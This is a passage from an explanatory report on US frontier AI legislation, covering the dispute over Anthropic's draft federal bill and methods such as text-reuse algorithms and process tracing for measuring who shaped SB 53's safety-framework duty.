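| Later standards | Agency can update guidance and review who is covered | Commerce sets minimum requirements | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
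| State law | Preempted only by a federal law as strong as the framework | Preempted on transparency, audits and incident reports | Preempted on the same subjects; states also cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The draft's use of the courts was an option in the June framework. The bigger change was in how it treated evaluators. Anthropic had described the problem of lenient evaluators and suggested remedies, but its bill let evaluators vouch for themselves and did not allow the government to set standards for them later. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

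Hashim was very critical of the draft but preferred it to the FRONTIER Act in some respects. In Hashim's view, the draft had good provisions on companies' security, and it addressed failures to contain a model and the risks of automated AI research.

### The advocacy groups object

Anthropic had now written the text and advocacy groups were demanding changes, the reverse of their roles in SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for one of its sponsors and was now Encode's general counsel, said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry".

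Calvin objected mainly to the draft's instructions for judges. The draft required a court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, users and the public, but not how leaving the model available might harm the public. The court would also decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Since the draft also barred states from suspending models, Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

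Bullock repeated his argument about Illinois, that without licences or standards, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". In July he had excused Illinois because a state has limited capacity to supervise auditors. That excuse does not apply to a bill that forbids the federal government to set standards, because the federal government has far more capacity.

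AVERI's Nat Purser focused on the draft's rigidity, saying that if Congress preempts state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Under Anthropic's draft, only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules.

The dispute over blocking is partly about who should have to go to court. The FRONTIER Act lets the government block a model first and leaves the developer to challenge the order, so a mistaken order would keep a safe model off the market for a while. Anthropic's draft requires the government to win in court first, so a dangerous model could stay available during the case. Anthropic had recently faced an order that it may have seen as mistaken. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.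 Bullock criticised the lack of due process but took no position on whether the danger justified the order.

Hashim thinks this kind of treatment by the government explains the draft. That treatment may explain why Anthropic chose the courts over other ways to block a model, but the company had already listed court enforcement as an option before the Fable order. Fear of arbitrary orders also doesn't explain well why the draft leaves evaluators without standards.

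### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's framework would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices. The draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law.

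He made his biggest concession on preemption. Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. In June the company had said federal law might take over evaluator licensing from the states. Leaving licensing to the states makes more sense if the federal bill doesn't include it.

Cimino defended the role of the courts in blocking models because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He agreed the standard should not be so high that the government could never use the power, and compared the procedure to urgent court action over workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that an AI catastrophe might be irreversible, and that even in workplace cases a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model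 down first and argue about it afterwards.

Cimino also said the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. That seems to conflict with Stanciuc's report that the draft barred every other agency or official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would similarly make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

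Cimino said Anthropic took the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion directly from California law, which is accurate. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. California uses them to decide which risks a company must describe and report, but the two federal texts also use them to limit when the government can stop a model. A high threshold reduces paperwork in a disclosure law, but in an emergency law it could leave the government unable to stop a model in a disaster that would kill 40 people. Mowshowitz called the California figures a compromise that had always been too high. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them, and added that they did not shield companies from liability.

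EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* summarises the account that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave on 7 December. Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting the company's approach, and that the result was less than a formal bill. He said he had not read it. He thought the team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and had made the preemption language too broad.

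Cimino and Amodei agree that the request came from Congress, but only Amodei said that the staff had exceeded their instructions. His account makes the draft weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leadership wanted, but the draft is still good evidence of what the company's policy staff were willing to offer lawmakers. Amodei said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join its lobbying of Congress and the states in the coming months.

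## Measuring influence by text reuse

Bullock read the Great American AI Act and SB 53 and noticed that parts of the first closely followed the second. Reading works for a pair of bills, but it is slow for hundreds, and two readers may disagree about what counts as a close match. Researchers therefore use software to measure text reuse, meaning the same or nearly the same wording in two documents. The software is good at finding copied wording but much worse at finding borrowed ideas. Even a strong match often doesn't show who copied from whom.

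### Counting shared phrases

The simplest measures of text reuse divide each text into word n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For example, the phrase "publish a safety framework" contains three two-word runs: "publish a", "a safety" and "safety framework". A text of w words contains w − n + 1 runs of length n.

Jaccard similarity is the share of all the distinct runs in either text that appear in both:

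J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of runs in the two texts, and the bars mean "the number of". For the two drafts, the result depends heavily on n.

| Length of run | Runs in both drafts | Runs in either draft | Jaccard similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 word | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 2 words | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 3 words | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Almost any two English texts share words like "of" and "the", so single words often match by accident. Longer runs of words seldom do, but a small edit can remove a match. Here, inserting "written" removes every three-word match.

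Jaccard similarity also works badly when one text is much longer than the other. If a legislature copies a 500-word proposal whole into a 100,000-word act, the similarity is only about 0.005. Containment avoids this by dividing by the size of one text alone:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The containment of the proposal in the act is 1, and the containment of the act in the proposal is about 0.005. The first number is usually more useful for studying influence because it measures how much of a group's proposal reached the law.

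### Aligning two passages

The Smith-Waterman algorithm handles small edits better. It finds the best-matching pair of passages in two texts while allowing for some inserted, missing or changed words. Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published it in 1981 for comparing biological sequences such as proteins, and it works equally well on sequences of words.

The algorithm fills in a table with a row for each word of the first text and a column for each word of the second. The number in row i and column j is the score of the best match that ends at those two words:

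H(i, j) = max(0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g)

The second option pairs the two words and adds s, which is a reward if they are the same and a penalty if they differ. The third and fourth options skip a word in one of the texts, with a penalty of g. The zero lets a new match begin anywhere, so unrelated text earlier in a document doesn't lower the score of a copied passage.

With s = 2 for the same word, s = −1 for different words and g = 1, the two drafts give this table:

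| | publish | a | written | safety | framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| publish | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| safety | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| framework | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

In the cell where both words are "safety", pairing them adds a reward of 2 to the 3 in the cell diagonally up and to the left, which makes 5. Coming from the cell above would give 2 − 1 = 1, and coming from the cell on the left would give 3 − 1 = 2. The cell gets the largest of these values, 5.

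The highest score in the table is 7. Tracing back from there through the cells that produced each score (7, 5, 3, 4, 2) recovers the match. The sideways step between 3 and 4 means the match skips "written". Four matching words at 2 points each, minus 1 for the skipped word, make 7. Comparing three-word runs had found nothing in common between these drafts.

The algorithm has two drawbacks for legal texts. It moves forward through both documents, so if a drafter swaps two sentences, it can't match both in a single passage. It is also slow, because two bills of 10,000 words each need a table of 100 million cells. Researchers often compare sections instead of whole bills, or use shared n-grams to choose which pairs to align.

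### Copied bills in Congress and the states

John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp brought this approach to the study of Congress in 2015. They used Smith-Waterman to compare sections of bills related to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. They then sorted the matches by hand, because a high score could have several causes. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (Kim, Griggs and colleagues, 2021) describes the six categories Wilkerson's team used, which ranged from a clear match of policy ideas to boilerplate and junk. The approach matters for judging failed legislation, because parts of a failed bill can still become law. Several phrases and provisions from SB 1047, for example, reappeared in SB 53.

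In 2014, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied a different kind of source, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). ALEC brings together companies and mostly conservative state legislators, and writes model bills for states to adopt. Hertel-Fernandez used leaked ALEC records to identify state bills based on these models, and found that legislators were more likely to use them when they lacked the time and staff to write their own. California has a full-time legislature with a large professional staff, so this evidence suggests that wholesale copying would be less common there than in most states.

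In the largest text-reuse study, "Copy, Paste, Legislate" (2019), USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared model bills with nearly a million bills from Congress and the 50 states. They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills over eight years, more than 2,100 of which had become law.

Hertel-Fernandez and the journalists both started from known source texts. Researchers studying frontier AI laws usually don't have one. Sponsors in California may give a legislator draft language, but they don't normally publish it. The closest equivalent to an ALEC model bill is the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which became public only through a leak.

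### Methods that recognise paraphrase

Drafters often keep an idea but reword it. To deal with this, Kim and colleagues trained language models on pairs of passages that people had already compared. They worked with the 10,621 bills of the 111th Congress (2009–2010), split into 175,736 subsections. They removed 26,055 subsections whose headings marked them as boilerplate, along with very short ones.

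Most random pairs of subsections have nothing to do with each other, so the team first needed a way to find promising pairs. They used an existing model that turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The team drew 5,400 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.85, and nine annotators sorted them into five classes. The team then dropped every pair that an annotator had marked as boilerplate, which left 4,721. Of these, 51 per cent shared no policy idea, so counting every pair above 0.85 as borrowing would have been wrong more than half the time.

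The models then learned to predict the annotators' labels. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a method misses real cases or reports false ones. The average F1 across the five classes was 76.9 for Legal-BERT, a model trained on legal text, and 37.7 for Smith-Waterman. The comparison is a little unfair to Smith-Waterman, an older method that had to sort pairs into five classes using a single score. A general model called RoBERTa did best, at 79.9, after the team added 10,000 artificial pairs made by cutting, inserting and swapping words, though its results varied widely by class.

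| Class | Meaning | RoBERTa's F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | Same text | 96.9 |
| Almost identical | Minor rewording, nearly the same idea | 77.6 |
| Related | More than half of the text shared | 76.3 |
| Partially related | Less than half of the text shared | 51.9 |
| Unrelated | No shared policy idea | 97.1 |

The software does worst on partially related texts, the class that matters most here because a company policy and a statute on the same subject would often fall into it. The annotators also agreed least about that class, so better software may not solve the problem.

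RoBERTa's advantage over Smith-Waterman shrank on Wilkerson's hand-sorted sections. RoBERTa put 52 per cent of them in the right category, compared with 43 per cent for Smith-Waterman. The two methods' scores tracked the human ratings about equally well, so Smith-Waterman, which dates from 1981, is still quite good for ranking pairs roughly by similarity.

To compare whole bills, Kim and colleagues found the best match in one bill for each subsection of the other, scored each match from 0 to 4, and divided the total score by the maximum possible. They did this in both directions and kept the higher result, for the same reason for using containment instead of Jaccard similarity. They checked the results against lobbying reports and found that pairs of bills that interest groups often listed in the same report tended to have higher similarity scores.

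In *Discovering Lobby-Parliamentarian Alignments through NLP*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2024) looked for shared views between lobby groups and members of the European Parliament. They collected 48,970 position papers from 2,558 groups and 51,432 speeches from the 2014–2019 term. They used a language model to summarise the documents, then compared the summaries by cosine similarity. For each politician and group, they kept the highest score among all pairs of documents, because a politician who agrees with a group on one subject will also give many speeches on others.

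A speech in favour of raising a tax and a paper in favour of cutting it can have similar vectors because both are about the same tax, so the team used a second model to discard pairs that probably contradicted each other.

The team also had nearly 105,000 amendments. They gave a language model the old and new wording of each article and had it write the sentence a lobby group might have written to ask for the change. This worked well for small edits, such as "shall" becoming "should", which turns a duty into a recommendation. When an amendment added or deleted a whole article, the model tended to make up a purpose, so the team left those amendments out.

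No list of true alignments exists to test such a method against. Suresh and colleagues used retweets between politicians and groups instead, and disclosed meetings as a second check. At the threshold they chose, the method identified 32.5 per cent of the pairs linked by a retweet and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. That false-alarm rate sounds low, but the others are very numerous. There were 666 politicians and 1,676 groups with known Twitter accounts, which makes about 1.1 million possible pairs, and only 8,754 had a retweet link. At those rates, roughly one flagged pair in twenty would have such a link. (Many of the rest may well share views without ever having retweeted each other.)

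Suresh and colleagues warn against treating alignment as influence, since a politician may have held a view long before the lobby group wrote its paper. They published results only for groups of politicians to avoid damaging anyone's reputation.

### Three definitions of catastrophic risk

Three definitions of catastrophic risk show how the simpler measures work on AI policy. The first is from Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, the second is from SB 53, as archived by AGORA, and the third is from the framework Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic later drafted a bill, which its head of federal affairs called "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz. This comparison uses the framework's wording.

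The 2023 passage has 29 words, from "large-scale devastation" to "without it". The SB 53 passage has 51, from "a foreseeable" to "a single incident", excluding the list of incidents that follows. The framework's definition has 27. The counts ignore capitals and punctuation, treat hyphenated words and contractions as single words, and omit the numeral that repeats "one billion dollars". The alignment scores use the same values as the small table above.

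| Pair | Jaccard, single words | Jaccard, three-word runs | Containment of the shorter text, three-word runs | Smith-Waterman score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 policy and SB 53 | 8/57 = 0.14 | 1/75 = 0.01 | 1/27 = 0.04 | 6 |
| 2023 policy and 2026 framework | 6/44 = 0.14 | 0/52 = 0 | 0/25 = 0 | 3 |
| SB 53 and 2026 framework | 21/40 = 0.53 | 14/60 = 0.23 | 14/25 = 0.56 | 40 |

The 2023 policy and SB 53 share one three-word phrase, "dollars in damage". Five of the eight words they share are "of", "or", "and", "that" and "in". This overlap alone would not suggest that the two texts are related. Anthropic's two definitions share even less wording, although the same company wrote both.

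The first 22 words of SB 53 and the framework are the same except that Anthropic twice replaced "frontier" with "covered". Those two changes break six of the three-word runs. If the software treats the two words as equivalent, containment rises from 0.56 to 0.80.

This kind of substitution is common because each bill has its own label for the companies and models it regulates. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 used to refer to "a large developer's" activities and "a foundation model" in the same two places. When comparing AI bills, it helps to replace these labels with a placeholder first, then compare their definitions separately. "Covered" and "frontier" differ legally here because Anthropic's framework starts at a tenth of California's computing threshold.

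The Smith-Waterman score of 40 comes from aligning a 26-word passage in each text, with 22 words the same and four different. The last matching word is an "or" that falls in the same position by accident and joins different things in each text. It adds one point, which makes little difference to a score of 40 but would matter more to a score of 6.

Here the source is clear without an algorithm. Anthropic describes its definition as consistent with existing state law and recommends in a footnote that legislators use one in line with SB 53's. The company therefore took its wording from the statute, whereas people who ask whether developers shaped the law usually have the reverse in mind.

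The October draft bill also uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. But CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports them in a journalist's paraphrase, so it would be wrong to count shared words from the article as text reuse.

### The same ideas in different words

Comparing the ideas in the three documents gives a different result. Each document's entries also draw on the passages around its definition.

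| Idea | 2023 policy | SB 53 | 2026 framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm on a large scale | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | "Significant" harm, with a reference to SB 53 |
| The model's part in it | Causes the harm directly, and it would not have happened otherwise | Contributes materially; information available elsewhere does not count | Contributes materially |
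| Misuse by people | Weapons and cyber threats | Expert help with weapons | Biological weapons and cyber operations |
| A model acting by itself | Autonomy and replication | Unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes; evading control | Loss of control |

The wording differs so much partly because the documents serve different purposes. In 2023 Anthropic was explaining its concerns to readers, so an example of the scale was enough. Courts have to apply a statute, so its drafter needs a number, a standard of causation and a list of exceptions. In California the Legislative Counsel also puts every bill into legal form. A legislator could therefore take the whole idea from a company's policy without using any of its sentences.

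When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill formalised its existing practices. It was also claiming that the bill's duties resembled what it already did, and a count of shared words would mostly miss that similarity.

Without shared words, it is hard to tell borrowing from coincidence. Anyone writing about disasters caused by AI would probably mention mass deaths, weapons and loss of control. The more general an idea is, the less its appearance in two documents proves. A specific list, such as the disclosures about outside testers that the July version of SB 53 shared with the California report, is stronger evidence of borrowing.

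Shared wording can also hide a disagreement. SB 53 and Anthropic's framework both define a critical safety incident, and their entries on models that deceive their developers are almost the same. Their entries on stolen model weights also look similar, but the framework leaves out SB 53's condition that the theft must result in death or injury. That condition decides whether a company has to report a theft, yet leaving it out would lower a similarity score only slightly. Kim and colleagues give the example of "tax credit" and "tax exemption", which differ by one word but are different policies.

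### Boilerplate and common ancestors

Legislatures use the same stock wording in thousands of bills, for instance to say that the rest of a law remains valid if a court strikes down part of it. Matches in such wording are not evidence of influence. Kim and colleagues removed sections with standard headings, which eliminates the obvious cases but leaves stock phrases inside ordinary sentences.

California's bills share the phrase "technical and organizational protocols" with Anthropic's 2023 announcement. But European data protection law has long required "technical and organisational measures", a phrase privacy lawyers everywhere know. Only the word "protocols" is unusual, so the match is much weaker evidence than it first appears that California's drafters had read Anthropic's announcement.

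To judge how unusual a phrase is, a researcher needs a baseline corpus, a large collection of comparable documents outside the suspected chain of influence. A common way to use it is to weight each shared phrase by its rarity:

weight = log₁₀(N / d)

N is the number of documents in the corpus and d is the number that contain the phrase. In a corpus of 10,000 bills, a phrase found in 1,000 of them has a weight of 1, and a phrase found in 10 has a weight of 3. The baseline should include privacy and cybersecurity laws as well as AI bills. Otherwise, the phrase about technical and organisational measures would look rarer than it is.

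A second kind of false match occurs when both documents drew on the same earlier text. Comparing only the New York and Illinois laws would suggest that one state had copied its definition of a safety framework from the other, when each could have copied it from California's.

The problem gets worse as more texts build on SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the Great American AI Act draft adopted many provisions from state laws but changed others, such as the definition of a critical safety incident. Anthropic was adapting some of the same provisions for its framework at about the same time. The draft and the framework are therefore bound to overlap, whether or not their writers ever spoke.

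A good method for such cases comes from editors of ancient manuscripts, who look for changes that two copies share but the older text lacks. If the federal draft and Anthropic's framework both departed from SB 53 in the same unusual words, that would suggest contact between their drafters or another shared source. Wording that both kept from SB 53 would not be evidence of either.

Language models may be a new type of common source for similar passages. If two offices ask the same model to draft a definition of catastrophic risk, they may get similar sentences without having read each other's work.

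### Dates and deletions

Dates rule out some explanations. SB 53 could not have taken its definition from a framework published nine months after it became law. But influence depends on when people first saw a text, which may have been before it was published. Anthropic's transparency proposal of July 2025 came out a day before Wiener's amendments to SB 53, for example, but drafts could have gone in either direction for weeks beforehand.

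Knowing which document came first doesn't prove that the later one was copied from it either, because both may draw on an earlier third document. A drafter who copies in a hurry may leave in a term that only the source document defines, or a cross-reference to a section that isn't there. These leftovers are better evidence of the direction of copying than a high similarity score.

All of these measures also miss deletions, because they only match words present in both texts. Much lobbying aims to get words taken out. If somebody asked for the removal of independent audits from SB 53, for example, the request left nothing in the final text to match. Software can compare two versions of a bill and show exactly what was removed, but a researcher needs letters, testimony or interviews to find out who wanted it removed.

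### A corpus for frontier AI laws

CSIS compared the provisions of the frontier AI bills, and Zhu tracked individual commitments through successive versions of company frameworks. A text-reuse study would have to combine bills, company frameworks and several other kinds of document in one collection.

| Material | Why the study needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Every dated version of each bill, including failed ones | Shows when a phrase entered or left |
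| Every version of each company's framework | A later version may have copied the law |
| Papers, model policies and legislative proposals | Possible sources outside the companies |
| Letters and testimony from supporters and opponents | Requests for specific wording, including deletions |
| Drafts of the EU Code and the comments on them | A separate process with many of the same experts |
| Laws on privacy, cybersecurity and product safety | Baseline for ordinary legal language |

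AGORA would be a convenient starting point because it stores AI laws as plain text, but its copies are unofficial and may omit footnotes and tables, so the researcher would have to check important matches against the official versions. Company documents are harder to collect. Anthropic's withdrawn versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework are among the texts most likely to show a company adopting a statute's language.

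The next step would be to rank all the earlier documents, including opponents', by how much of their rare wording appears in each clause of a law. If SB 53 overlapped with the Chamber of Commerce's letters as much as with Anthropic's policy, the overlap with Anthropic wouldn't suggest that the company had any special influence. People who don't know where each passage came from should then check the highest matches, as Wilkerson and colleagues did for health care.

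The researcher could test the whole procedure on cases where the source is already known. It ought to identify SB 53 as the source of Anthropic's 2026 definition, and California as the source of the definition that New York repeats. Anthropic's requests for changes to SB 1047 would be a harder test, because several that the legislature granted in full were for deletions, which a method based on shared words would probably miss.

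Lobbying records could help narrow the search. Groups that lobby Congress must report which bills they lobbied on, though many entries don't make clear whether the group supported or opposed them. These reports would be useful for the FRONTIER Act but not for the state laws, because each state has its own disclosure rules for lobbying.

The largest gap would still be private drafts. Encode and the other sponsors of SB 53 may have supplied whole paragraphs of the bill, but if those paragraphs were never published separately, the software has no source text to compare with it. A sponsor's low score would therefore be weak evidence of how much influence it had, while companies that publish long policies would have many more passages that could match the bill.

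## Tracing who caused a provision

Software can find SB 1047's definition of a safety protocol inside SB 53, but it can't show why, in July 2025, Senator Wiener brought back the duty to publish one. Researchers approach such questions with process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence each step should have left. They can do this without a large collection of bills, but the claim must be precise enough for evidence to disprove it.

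### The four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera set out four tests of evidence in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), based on how certain the evidence is to exist if a claim is true and how unlikely it is if the claim is false. Andrew Bennett later sorted the tests by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting a claim.

| Test | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Example for a claim that a sponsor supplied a clause |
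| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw-in-the-wind | No | No | The sponsor praises the clause in public |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The sponsor was in touch with the legislator before the clause appeared |
| Smoking-gun | No | Yes | An email shows the legislator's staff pasting in the sponsor's wording |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | A complete drafting file names the supplier of every clause |

A claim that fails a hoop test can be rejected, but passing provides little support because many false claims also pass. In a smoking-gun test, a single email could establish the claim, but failing to find it barely weakens the claim, since people often agree on wording by phone. Doubly decisive tests, which settle a claim whether it passes or fails, are rare because they require a nearly complete record.

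*Process-Tracing Methods* (2013), by Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen, recommends testing each part of a causal chain separately. A company policy from 2023 and a similar statute from 2025 are good evidence about the two ends of a chain, but researchers need separate evidence for the steps in between.

### The tests as probabilities

Little real evidence is strictly necessary or sufficient, so Bennett and others also put the tests in Bayesian form:

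posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a researcher gives odds of 1 to 1 to the claim that SB 53's framework duty came from company policies through the bill's sponsors, and then reads a sponsor's statement that the bill turns company commitments into law. If the claim is true, the probability of such a statement is 0.9. If it is false, the probability is still 0.6, because sponsors like to make a bill look cheap to comply with. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent.

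Next the researcher looks for a sponsor's early draft of the clause. Suppose the chance of finding one is 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. Finding the draft multiplies the odds by 20, which raises them to 30 to 1, or about 97 per cent. A thorough search that finds nothing multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.99, which lowers them to about 1.2 to 1, or 55 per cent. If nobody has searched, the odds should not change.

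A researcher can easily count the same evidence several times. Three sponsors working on one campaign will probably make the same argument in their press releases. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each release would raise them to about 3.4 to 1, although the second and third releases add little to the first.

### Testing the sponsor route to SB 53

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. If these groups carried the framework requirement from company policies into the bill, each step below should have left evidence.

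| Step | Trace it should leave | What the public record holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies had frameworks before legislators wrote the duty | Dated policies | Anthropic's policy of September 2023, almost five months before SB 1047 |
| The sponsors knew of the frameworks and wanted them in law | Letters, interviews, press releases | Several statements, including Nathan Calvin's 2024 interview about SB 1047 |
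| The sponsors gave the duty to Wiener's office | Drafts, emails, calendar entries | Accounts of the sponsors' technical help on SB 1047; for SB 53, the committee analyses include no sponsor's draft |
| Wiener adopted it for that reason | Staff notes or testimony | Wiener credits the governor's working group |
| The duty survived amendment | Dated versions of the bill | It is in the July, September and final texts |

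The first and last steps easily pass their hoop tests, and the evidence of what the sponsors wanted is also good. The day after the July amendments, Encode AI (2025) announced that SB 53 "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the September hearing, Encode's Adam Billen told legislators that the bill would be the first to hold companies "accountable to those promises" (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

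The evidence is weakest for the handover to Wiener's office. A California Senate floor analysis lists the three groups as the bill's "source", but that only means they sponsored it. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) had named the same three in April, when the bill contained no framework duty. The groups' letter for that hearing argued for protecting researchers and engineers who report dangers. Because the sponsors were the same before and after the duty was added, sponsorship alone can't explain the addition. The sponsors may have been holding the duty back until the working group finished its report, but that is a guess.

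Older evidence counts against the strict form of the claim. Wiener consulted the Alignment Research Center and announced SB 294, and Calvin says he looked for the groups that became SB 1047's sponsors only after that. Calvin worked for one of those groups, so he had little reason to play down their part. The general idea of requiring responsible scaling therefore seems to have reached Wiener without them.

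Other parts of the duty also came from different sources. SB 1047's sponsors probably helped with the details of its written protocol, but Anthropic asked for the requirement to publish a redacted copy, and committee staff suggested SB 53's capability thresholds.

The evidence supports the looser claim that company policies were a major source of the duty and that sponsors helped turn them into legislation. An evaluator, a developer and a legislative committee also carried parts of the duty into the bills. It is still unclear who proposed restoring the duty in 2025.

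### Did it come from the working group?

Wiener says SB 53 drew on the report by Newsom's working group. In the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill's sponsors also call the report the foundation of the bill. They add that the rules on internal use and cybersecurity "directly mirror" the report's recommendations, and that other parts mirror Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers disclose.

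This fails a hoop test as an account of where the duty began, because SB 1047 had required published protocols, including cybersecurity safeguards, the year before the report came out.

The report is a much better explanation of why the duty came back. Wiener restored the duty three weeks after the report's final version appeared, and Newsom had asked for an empirical basis when he vetoed SB 1047. The timing fits other causes too. A week before the amendments, the US Senate had dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Encode had campaigned against with five open letters. New York's legislature also passed the RAISE Act in June, which contained a similar protocol duty that California could have borrowed.

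Wiener and the sponsors had a strong reason to credit the working group while they needed Newsom's signature. That reason was weaker on 29 September, after he had signed. *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), published by Economic Security Project, an affiliate of one sponsor, still stated that the law followed the group's recommendations. This is slightly better evidence than the earlier statements, though advocates can still benefit from thanking a governor after a bill becomes law.

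The Bayesian formula requires explanations that can't both be true. The working group and the company policies could both explain the provision, because the group's report used company frameworks as evidence. A researcher would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether Wiener would have restored the duty in 2025 if the report had advised against it. Restoring it would probably have been much harder for him.

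### Did it come from international commitments?

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came after SB 1047's first draft, so they can't be the origin of the bill's written protocol. They could have encouraged the change that August to publishing the protocol, although Anthropic's letter is more direct evidence of what prompted it.

The sponsors often used the phrase "voluntary commitments", which doesn't help trace a provision to its source because it could mean a company's own policy or a promise made at a summit. Calvin mentioned the Seoul and White House commitments when explaining SB 1047. The findings in the July version of SB 53 recorded that developers had "voluntarily committed to creating safety and security protocols", without naming an occasion.

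The final law also requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. That clause is not in the July text. It appears in the September version analysed by the California Assembly, two months after the framework duty returned, so it is evidence about a later addition. The committee names the EU's AI Act as an inspiration, but it does so when discussing which developers the bill should cover.

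International commitments probably made the duty easier to defend, since many companies had accepted something similar. There is much less evidence that anyone used those commitments to draft the duty.

### Was it the weakest duty that industry would accept?

This explanation fits the narrowing of the bill between July and September, which the committee attributed to opposition concerns. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* also quotes a message from Wiener about the July amendments that ends "No liability."

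But much of the industry did not accept the result. Registered opposition, including groups that wanted more amendments, grew from six organisations in July to nine in September. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, but representatives of the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress repeated their objections in person on 11 September.

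The developers' positions are harder to determine. Anthropic supported the bill. Assembly member Diane Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, and he replied that he couldn't speak for them. A company can leave objections to its trade association, so its silence is not good evidence that it accepted the bill.

The September text was also stricter in places. The July version required a large developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol, and the September version added "comply with" and gave smaller frontier developers new disclosure duties. Someone seeking only the weakest acceptable rule would have had little reason to add these requirements.

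A better version of this rival explanation is that Wiener wanted the strongest duty Newsom would sign. Wiener told the hearing that he had worked intensively with stakeholders, "including the administration". Billen said the last amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. The administration may therefore have caused some of the changes that the trade groups' July letter can't explain, such as the removal of audits. But neither Wiener nor Billen connected it to a particular change.

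### Getting what you wanted without causing it

Political scientists sometimes measure influence by preference attainment, or how close the final policy comes to what a group wanted. The sponsors did well by that measure, but a group can also score well when the policy it wanted would have been adopted without its involvement.

Without these sponsors, Wiener would still have had SB 1047's text, the working group's report, New York's bill and Anthropic's transparency proposal, and he could have drafted a framework duty from any of them. So the sponsors probably had less effect on whether SB 53 included such a duty than on its details and its chances of passing. They may have mattered more in 2023 and 2024, when there were fewer examples to copy and Wiener was looking for help with the technical detail.

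Without the company policies, more would have changed. SB 53's supporters could not have argued that the bill asked for little beyond what companies already did. The working group would have lacked much of its evidence, and committee staff would have had no thresholds to quote. A legislature might still have required safety plans, as governments do for nuclear plants and oil rigs, but it would probably have had to write more of the content itself.

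Preference attainment can also understate influence. The trade groups, for example, won several changes to SB 53 but still opposed it. A governor with a veto can also change a bill without contacting anyone, if its author leaves out what he expects the governor to reject. That influence leaves no letter or record of a meeting, though a drafter's notes or a later interview might mention it.

### Studies of influence on the EU AI Act

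Researchers have studied influence on the EU's AI Act in more detail. *What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, analysed 326 of the 440 position papers that groups submitted to a European Commission consultation in 2020. Lake used fixed rules to sort sentences into themes such as innovation, fundamental rights and oversight, then grouped the papers into six clusters by how much they emphasised each theme. Companies and business associations made up about 70 per cent of the industry-oriented cluster.

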